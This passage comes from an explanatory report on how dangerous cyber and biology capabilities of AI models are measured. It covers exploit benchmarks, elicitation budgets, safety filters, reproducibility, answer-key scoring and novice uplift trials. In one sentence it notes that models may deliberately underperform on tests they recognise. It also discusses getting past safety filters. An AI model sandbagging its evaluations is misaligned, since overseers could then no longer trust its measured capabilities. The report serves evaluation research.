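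The formula overstates the benefit of repetition when some tasks are much harder than others. Mythos Preview got beyond V8's sandbox in 33% of individual runs. If the runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 70% of the flaws would have had at least one success in three runs. The actual figure was 51%, because runs on the same flaw tended to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, a 5% average could mean that a model always succeeds on one target in 20 and never on the others, so more attempts would not help. Testers should therefore publish results for each task, since an overall average does not show how much an attacker would gain by persisting.

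Cost gives some guidance on how many attempts to allow. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task on ExploitGym. At that rate, 50 attempts at one flaw would cost about $1,700, which many criminals could afford. Wiz, a security company, reports that a solved task on its own benchmark, *Cyber Model Arena*, typically cost much less, at $0.77, and took about four minutes.

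The risk of detection, as well as money, can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Someone who develops an exploit against a private copy of a program loses little when an attempt fails, while an intruder in a live network may set off an alarm. Tests of a red line about developing exploits should therefore allow hundreds of attempts, and tests of one about entering a monitored network perhaps only a few. In either case, the testers need a budget at least as large as that of the attacker assumed in the red line.

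### Why a capable model can fail

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a system's best performance, using tools, prompts, time and multiple attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results on some tasks more than differences between model versions.

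Time is the easiest condition to vary. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore reran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing afterward. Mythos Preview gained quickly in the first hour and was still adding successes well after the second hour, with no clear plateau.

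The two-hour limit therefore hardly affected Opus 4.6, but it concealed part of what Mythos Preview could do. Across all models, the main runs exploited about 190 different flaws. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239, although some of the increase may come from another attempt rather than the extra hours. A flat curve like Opus 4.6's is good evidence that more time alone would not help, but it doesn't rule out gains from better tools or instructions.

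A token limit can have the same effect as a time limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber test set could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some required up to 50 million. AISI noted that Mythos Preview was still improving on the institute's simulated networks when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Yet AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete rely on a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that even with that cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the estimates for those two models are limited by the tasks as well as by the token budget.

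A model's score also depends on the software around it. In Wiz's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% with one agent program and 59.3% with another. ExploitGym gave its agents no tools made specifically for analyzing or exploiting flaws. It gave them nearly identical instructions, though only Mythos Preview received an extra file of guidance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favor one model and that tailoring instructions to each model might raise the scores.

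Some failures happen because the model refuses to try. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of ExploitGym's tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23, even though the testers had special access intended to remove safety filters. When the team switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model had used any tools, and the rest got no further than initial exploration. GPT-5.5 exploited no flaws, compared with 120 without the filters. Zero successes in 898 tasks would give an upper bound of 0.33% on its success rate. That bound would be reasonable evidence about what GPT-5.5 gives a user who makes a plain request, but it would be wrong as a measure of what the model could do for someone who got past the filters or stole it.

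In the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and succeeded on seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and succeeded on 15. Opus 4.7 also ran below its highest reasoning setting. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence that it was less capable than Opus 4.6.

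In some cases, the model may have been right to stop. ExploitGym doesn't include a known working exploit for every flaw, and Wang and colleagues accept that some tasks may be impossible. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is 17% of all 898 but 66% of the 239 that at least one run solved. Its success rate on the solvable tasks among the 898 is therefore between 17% and 66%.

Models may also underperform deliberately on tests they recognize, and a larger budget would not necessarily correct this.

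### Two RAND studies and the shelf life of a failure

Two studies by the US research organization RAND show how quickly a negative result can become outdated. The UK AISI commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), to find out whether AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. The randomized trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of linked steps ending in a complete attack.

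The study measured uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with AI than similar people achieve without it. The gains in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. Among those who completed a challenge, people with AI were faster than those without it, by a factor of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either.

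A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Suppose 8 of 40 novices complete a chain without AI and 15 of another 40 complete it with AI. The gain is 17.5 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points, so a trial of that size could miss a large effect. Refusals may also have reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

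RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every capture-the-flag challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human operators mostly dealt with processes that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete tasks that people with some security training had failed to complete with a 2025 chatbot.

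The retest does not show that the trial was wrong, because the trial measured how much chatbots helped people and the retest measured what agents could do almost by themselves. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of those changes. The comparison also can't measure uplift, because the retest had no new group of people working without AI. But showing that a task is possible doesn't require a control group, and the agents' success was enough to overturn any conclusion that the harder challenges were beyond novices with AI.

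The trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published it on May 28. The retest describes capabilities as of April, so the trial's most reassuring finding was already out of date when it was published.

The retest is also limited because its challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attacks alone omit any help that AI gives to defenders. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had left on the target. They warn that agents could similarly reuse earlier break-ins on systems that nobody has fully repaired. It also means that a test run may not be independent of the previous one unless testers reset the target.

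A valid pass does not expire the way a failure can. If Opus 4.6 solved a challenge in April 2026, that version of the model can still solve it under the same conditions. A failure applies only to one model with one set of tools and one budget, and any of these may improve. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that eighteen months earlier, models had consistently failed challenges requiring basic attack skills. Even an unchanged model can do more when somebody builds better software around it.

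Developers should therefore date a negative result and say what would require a new test, such as a new agent program or a much larger budget. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's measurement is a lower bound on what a model can do, and that the developer should publish it as one, with the elicitation conditions. This is especially important for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if someone later finds they can do more. The paper concedes that not knowing a model's upper limit is also the best argument for restricting access to it.

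### What a second party needs to repeat a pass

Another tester can repeat a positive result by replaying the saved exploit on a fresh copy of the target, which confirms that the exploit works, or by running the model again, which tests whether the model can produce one. A red-line claim about a model depends on the second method, which requires much more information.

| What the second party needs | What can go wrong without it |
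|---|---|
| A fixed environment, reset before each run | The target is easier or harder, or still contains traces of an earlier attack |
| The exact model version and active safeguards | An update or a filter changes the result |
| Prompts, agent software and random seeds | A difference in setup or luck looks like a difference in ability |
| Limits on time, tokens and attempts | Too small a budget makes a real ability look absent |
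| Transcripts and submitted exploits | Nobody can check how the model succeeded |
| Access to the model | Others can replay the exploit but cannot test the model |

Seeds, the starting values for a computer's random choices, can reproduce the target's memory layout, for example, but they may not make a model repeat its answers if its provider does not let users control the sampling. Stanford AIMS Lab also lists changes in prompt format and unannounced drift in a provider's service as sources of variation between runs. The second party should therefore try to reproduce a success rate instead of one exact run.

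Reproducing a success can require more runs than the original test. If a model's true success rate is 30%, nine attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the true rate is 7%, the low end of the confidence interval for three successes in 10, the same chance takes 42 attempts. At that rate, a second tester who made only 10 attempts would have about an even chance of seeing no successes, even though the model has the ability.

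ExploitGym supplies much of what the table lists. Wang and colleagues packaged the environments so that others can run them, and published the agents' software versions, reasoning settings, time limit and computing resources. But Mythos Preview, which achieved the best result, is missing from their list of exact model versions and was available only to selected partners, so an outsider could not repeat the paper's main finding.

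AI developers have often reported less. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts, covers tests made up of chemistry and biology questions. It requires the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Its summary checklist has no item for random seeds or transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues caution that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the model, the agent software or the test may be private.

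Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, but only eight were met in full by any report. No report gave full details of elicitation or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Counting only each report's best-documented test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report five of 19. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test that all three companies had used.

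Reed and colleagues chose these three reports, which date from spring 2025, partly because they were among the most detailed available. They believe reporting has improved over time. Their scores depend on their own judgment, and the standard does not cover cyber tests. Still, Kaur found a similar problem in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested, and no document described how strongly the cases were correlated.

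Even exact numbers can leave the rate of harmful responses unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases in 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, so the published numbers do not show how often they would receive a harmful one.

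Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details that might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest giving the full account to an independent third party that can check it and publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* goes further and calls for giving independent parties the resources to do their own elicitation. Only the second arrangement would reveal an ability that the developer's own testers failed to elicit.

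## Biology tests scored against an answer key

A second tester can safely repeat a cyberattack because the target is a copy that nobody depends on, but there is no harmless copy of a dangerous pathogen. Making the pathogen to check whether a model's instructions work would create the danger the red line is meant to prevent, so testers have nothing to use as a flag. They can have people carry out harmless laboratory work instead, but that is slow and expensive. Most biology tests therefore cover only what a model writes about laboratory work, and testers score its answers against a key that experts agreed on beforehand.

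### Troubleshooting a failed experiment

Many of these tests require the model to work out why an experiment failed. A harmless example is extracting DNA from strawberries, a common school experiment. Students mash the fruit with salt and detergent, filter the mixture and add cold alcohol, which makes the DNA clump into white threads. To turn this into a test question, an expert replaces the alcohol with cold water and adds that the students followed every step but no threads appeared. The model receives the altered procedure and the result, and has to name the cause or suggest a fix. The answer key is "use alcohol instead of water". A model that advised mashing the fruit for longer would get no credit, although poor mashing can also spoil the result.

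A program can check a multiple-choice answer against the key, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer in the model's own words matches. If the key calls for adding alcohol at the end, "add ethanol at the end" clearly matches, since ethanol is an alcohol, but "check the last liquid" is debatable.

ProtocolQA, part of the 2024 practical biology research benchmark LAB-Bench, asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures with a planted error. Its successor, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions written by experts, as described in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). They took a published procedure or one of their own and introduced an error, such as a changed temperature, that would unambiguously make the experiment fail. They then described a failed result and asked for the error that caused it. Models answer in their own words and are allowed to name only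 one error, because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

BioLP-bench, also from 2024, consists of common laboratory procedures, each with a critical mistake added. The model has to find and correct the mistake, and another model grades its answer. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virus research but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones.

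The table compares model scores with those of human experts. The later figures come from three sources. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) covers ProtocolQA2, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the text-only questions of a 2026 version of VCT. The third source, LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench*, is a public leaderboard.

| Test | Human experts | Early model result | Later model result |
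|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | o1-preview: 81% | ProtoPilot: 63.2% on ProtocolQA2 |
| BioLP-bench | 38% | o1-preview: 36% | Grok-4.1 Thinking: 37.0% |
| VCT | 22.2% | Leading model of 2025: better than 94% of experts | GLM-5.2: 56.4% on the 2026 version (experts: 21.1%) |

Laurent and colleagues made their new questions harder and more realistic, and models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench, so the lower score on ProtocolQA2 does not mean that models got worse. ProtoPilot's developers were presenting their own system. General models with tools came close to it, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 59.0%, and both now have successors.

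Whether a model beats experts can depend on the answer format. OpenAI's o1-preview scored slightly above experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. But when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing methods, o3, a later and stronger model, had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had written its own open-answer version by then, which probably explains the reversal. GPT-4o similarly scored 53% on ProtocolQA but only 17% on BioLP-bench, which gives no answer options.

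The expert baselines are also hard to compare. The experts for ProtocolQA were PhD-level scientists, while those for BioLP-bench were graduate students, so the drop in expert scores from 79% to 38% may partly reflect who took the test. The BioLP-bench leaderboard lists only Grok-4.1 Thinking, so that model's score of 37.0% is weak evidence about what the best models can do now.

A more basic objection is that planted errors may not resemble the problems people have in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes this point about ProtocolQA and adds that a malicious actor could look up the correct procedure, which is public. In the strawberry example, anyone who found the original instructions would see that they call for alcohol. The objection is weaker for VCT, which Epoch AI considers harder and less artificial. Someone who has the right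 instructions may still need help when the experiment fails.

### How strict scoring widens a gap

VCT gives no partial credit. The formula for its score is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they differ at all. This makes guessing ineffective. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, and ten allow 1,024.

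The same rule makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question has seven statements and a test taker's errors are independent. Someone who judges 80% of the statements correctly would get 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 92% correctly would get about 56%. These figures are close to the real scores of the experts and GLM-5.2 on the 2026 version. GLM-5.2's score is more than two and a half times the experts', but under these assumptions it leads by only 12 percentage points per statement. The result still supports a claim that the model knows more than the experts about the subjects tested, but it doesn't show that the model is two and a half times as useful to someone in a laboratory.

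Even exact matching can miss a correct answer. The instructions for VCT and two related tests included a dollar sign as part of a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers. The scoring program then treated clear selections as missing. Beam's developer, Reflection, removed the dollar signs before scoring so that a formatting error would not look like a lack of knowledge.

Models also outscore experts on similar tests. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the 13 models that Reflection compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the expert reference was 31%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that runs several of these tests, reported that one model it examined before release exceeded all expert scores. An expert baseline is therefore no longer very useful for distinguishing current models from each other, though it still shows that they have passed a meaningful level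 of knowledge.

### Judgment fixed in advance

Experts finalize the answer key before the test, so every model is scored against the same standard. GLM-5.2 scored 4.4 points higher than Beam, and lenient grading cannot explain the gap because Reflection scored both models against the same VCT key.

But mistakes in the key are just as consistent. If experts mark a false statement as true, every model that correctly rejects it loses credit, and repeating the test will not reveal the problem. *Speak to a Protein* describes a case in BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Leading models originally scored only about 17% on its open-answer questions. Domain experts later made a 50-task selection, removing or rewriting ambiguous questions and correcting faulty answers. The low scores had reflected flaws in the benchmark as well as the models' limits.

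Strict scoring magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 2% of statements and each question had seven statements, about 13% of questions would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁷). A model with perfect knowledge would then score only about 87%. These mistakes are worrying for red lines because they make a capable model look less capable.

Asking more experts does not always produce a correct answer key. *Biocoder*, which presents a programming language for laboratory procedures, gives an example from plant DNA extraction. Step 6 of one laboratory's instructions was to "repeat the extraction". In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, most took this to mean going back to step 4, but the person who wrote the instructions had meant step 3. A key based on the majority vote would have marked step 3 wrong, and the difference could change the outcome of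 the experiment.

In other cases, several answers are right. A laboratory that has run out of one chemical may be able to use any of three substitutes, and a key that lists only one would mark the other two wrong. ProtocolQA2 uses planted errors with unambiguous effects to try to avoid this problem. Another solution is a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should cover and the marks each is worth. *LifeSciBench* uses rubrics that scientists write for each task and other experts review.

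*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared published procedures with versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. The differences supplied 149 tasks and the points that a good answer had to cover. Because they came from scientists' actual work, this approach largely answers the objection about artificial errors. At least two scientists, each with a PhD and three or more years of laboratory experience, reviewed every task.

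Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even counting only its best answer out of ten on each task, Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the marks. Sivakumar and colleagues did not give the test to human experts, so nobody knows whether a working scientist would score higher or lower than 59.2%.

Scoring with rubrics also reintroduces judgment. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models compared, gave each item zero, one or two points. A record of what one scientist changed doesn't show that a different change would have failed. Models did worse on tasks that depended on an expert's sense of the "best" or "most likely" approach. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of practical knowledge, but some models may have proposed workable alternatives that the rubric did not credit.

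Reviewers can keep an answer key reliable by discarding disputed questions. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only tasks that reviewers rated highly for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy and overall quality. This makes the remaining questions fairer, but it may leave out parts of laboratory work where competent people disagree. Review also limits the size of a test. *BioProBench* contains more than 550,000 tasks generated from 27,000 human-written procedures, far more than specialists could realistically check one by one.

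### Tasks that a computer can verify

Some biology tasks need no list of correct answers because a program can test whatever the model proposes. One example is designing primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where a laboratory should start copying a longer sequence. Many different primers can work, so a key with one correct pair would reject good designs. Laurent and colleagues run a simulated copying reaction with the model's primers. They use similar custom checks for 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences, with 20 variants of each of 20 question types.

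Another 14 tasks require a complete plan for joining pieces of DNA, including the materials and every step. The model writes the plan in a simple formal language, and a program simulates it. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* uses narrower problems, in which the right analysis leads to one exact output. This lets researchers compare models with the thousands of people who have attempted the same problems.

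SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes a task in which a model has to divide a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could rejoin. A program checks the length of the pieces, their number, the overlaps between them, and whether they reproduce the original sequence exactly, and a design has to pass all four checks. Beam passed in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1%), and three other models passed every time. Reflection left out two more attempts in which Beam ran out of time. Counting them as failures would lower Beam's score to 76.7%. The test used only ten sequences, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten at least once, so it can no longer separate strong models very well.

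The checks resemble the oracles in cyber tests, except that an exploit runs on a real copy of the target program, while a DNA design is tested only in a simulation of biology. Reflection notes that passing the checks doesn't prove that a supplier would make the pieces or that they would join correctly in a laboratory. A pass is therefore sound evidence that a model can produce a design with the stated properties, but weaker evidence that the design would work.

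Computer checks also work only for tasks with properties that someone can state exactly, such as whether two pieces of DNA overlap. Troubleshooting tests still depend on an answer key because a program cannot determine why a particular cell culture died unless somebody has already established the cause.

### The study of novices on eight task sets

Most of the scores so far come from models working alone, but many red lines concern what people can do with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured this on eight sets of biology tasks. It compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who could use the internet but no AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

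The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from mostly nontechnical fields, such as English and film, worked on six written tests over two months, including VCT, LAB-Bench and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without models, and each typically completed one task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for a long virology task.

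Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The adjusted accuracy without models was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, close to the paper's figure of "over 17%". Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, which is still a large gain, but more than four out of five answers were wrong even with help.

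The gains varied widely between tests. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT, from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on the ABC-Bench task of dividing DNA sequences. On the three tests with several correct statements per question, novices with models also did better under partial credit, needing fewer corrections to reach the right selection.

The long virology task was the only one of the eight on which models did not help. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups had received the research paper on which the task was based, so they had much less information to search for. The team had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Both problems make this result weak evidence that models are no help with longer tasks.

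Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on VCT, where experts scored 22.2%, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where experts scored 31.0%. On a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. The results show that a novice with a model and more time can outscore an expert, but not that the novice has become an expert.

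Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, they scored 60.5% to the novices' 42.2%. Many participants would apparently have scored higher by copying a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A developer that reports only the novices' scores from an uplift study can therefore underestimate what a model makes possible, because the novices may not yet know how to use the model well.

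The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This lead is less impressive because the set had only 18 tasks and a few participants found some of the questions online, which led the team to stop collecting answers early.

Other parts of the design limit the conclusions. All the answers on the written tests came from ten people. Some participants in the study had experience testing or prompting models, which most novices lack. Participants knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers tracked model use on their own platform but couldn't rule out that people in the control condition had used AI elsewhere.

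The paper also states that 89.6% of participants with model access gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is based largely on participants not mentioning difficulty in their written comments, so someone who never ran into a safeguard would count the same as someone who easily got around one.

The study is best at measuring whether a novice can arrive at the answer in the key. A novice in a laboratory would also have to recognize that answer as correct, and participants were poor at this. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. In a laboratory, a wrong answer may waste weeks of work, or the novice may notice the problem and correct it. Only a physical trial can show which is more common.

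## Laboratory trials scored by physical results

In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work and are scored on what they produce instead of against an expert's answer key. If a novice has to keep cells alive, a machine can count the living ones. If the task is to assemble a piece of DNA, sequencing shows whether it matches the target. Novices can use a different method from the expert's and still score well.

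A single success is weaker evidence in a laboratory trial than in a cyber test. A model that captures a flag while working alone must have done the work itself, but a novice who grows healthy cells with a model's help might have managed with a textbook. Testing whether a model helps novices means measuring uplift, so testers need a comparison group that works without the model. They assign people to the groups at random so that the most able ones are unlikely to all end up in one group. The comparison group usually has internet access because a real novice would have it too.

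### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked 10 employees with no wet-lab experience to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Everyone had up to two attempts at the three-day procedure.

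Four people in the model group and three in the internet group finished the procedure. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, confirmed proinsulin for only three of the four in the model group and two of the three in the internet group. The pilot defined success as detecting the protein, but its main text gives the number who finished.

With five people per group, a difference of one person is no evidence either way. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so nobody knows how far either group would have got alone. The pilot was more useful as preparation for larger trials. In an early version, volunteers used a model that could process video and speech, and the model's instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have.

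Romero-Severson and colleagues drew up criteria for a good stand-in task, a harmless substitute for dangerous work. It should stay safe even when a novice makes mistakes, and it should resemble the work the threat involves. People should be able to attempt each part even if they failed the one before, and an instrument should measure the result wherever possible. Finally, almost nobody in the comparison group should be able to finish, since a model cannot add much to a task that most people complete without it. The proinsulin task was too easy to meet this last criterion.

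### 153 novices and five tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

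All participants first received four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but software blocked its access to AI models.

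The tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used adeno-associated virus as a stand-in, which does not cause disease and cannot multiply by itself. They also used unrelated materials, so their products could not combine into anything hazardous. Participants received goals instead of instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human guidance. They could try as often as they liked.

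The table shows what counted as success and how many people achieved it. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the models if using them made no difference.

| Task | Result required | With models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | Error and variation of no more than 5% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | Enough living cells after each of three rounds of growth | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
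| Molecular cloning (core) | Two pieces of DNA that match their target sequences | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | A set concentration of the harmless virus's genetic material | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | An estimate within a factor of two of the true amount | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | All three core results | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Participants submitted them under code numbers, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups. This precaution is sensible even when an instrument does the measuring, because someone who expects models to help might retest a borderline sample from the group that had one. The participants inevitably knew whether they had a model.

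Researchers still had to decide where to set the thresholds. After the trial, but before the analysts learned who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value because they had given participants too little DNA to make the original target realistic. The change could not have been meant to favor either group, but it did change what counted as success. In the model group, 14 people passed the new final threshold, while only 10 reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress.

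### What the trial can exclude

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the completion rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have had any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

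The result is more informative in percentage points: the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval of −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. The trial excludes absolute gains of either size under its conditions, but it does not exclude the corresponding ratios, which are both slightly more than a doubling. Whether models could still have crossed a red line for "substantial help" therefore depends on whether the line is defined as a ratio or in percentage points.

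The best sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where success was 13.6 percentage points higher with models, although the interval ran from −1.8 to 28.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without them, with a P value of 0.025. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment and the team did not correct for testing several outcomes. The P values are also one-sided, which means they test only for a benefit, and two-sided values for cell culture would be roughly twice as large.

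Participants with AI access also tended to get further before they failed. They did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the estimated probability that AI access helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, according to a statistical model. The count of 21 exaggerates the evidence because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step. Some early steps were also easy to pass. In molecular cloning, participants with AI access submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others.

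Because so few people finished, the team added an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. From this model, the team estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

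### How many novices a trial needs

The number of participants needed depends heavily on how many would succeed without a model. A standard approximation for the size of each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take 7.85 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or about 320 people per group. The trial had fewer than a quarter of that number. Its plan for about 75 per group was reasonable for the rates the team expected, but the actual rates were far lower.

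A harder task makes a doubling even more difficult to detect. If only 1% of people could finish without a model, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group to detect a rise to 2%. The advice to choose a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete makes sense for testing a different claim, that a model lets novices do something they otherwise could not do at all. If nobody in the internet group had finished the core tasks, five completions in the model group would have been enough for a significant result (one-sided P = 0.03).

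Five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet and no model, so the four completions with models cannot show that AI made the difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their pilot that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in ability and motivation. They would rather record in detail where participants go wrong and how a model changes that. Such a record is valuable for designing safeguards, but less useful to a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a red line, because it doesn't establish how much the model helped.

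### Why the gains on written tests shrank

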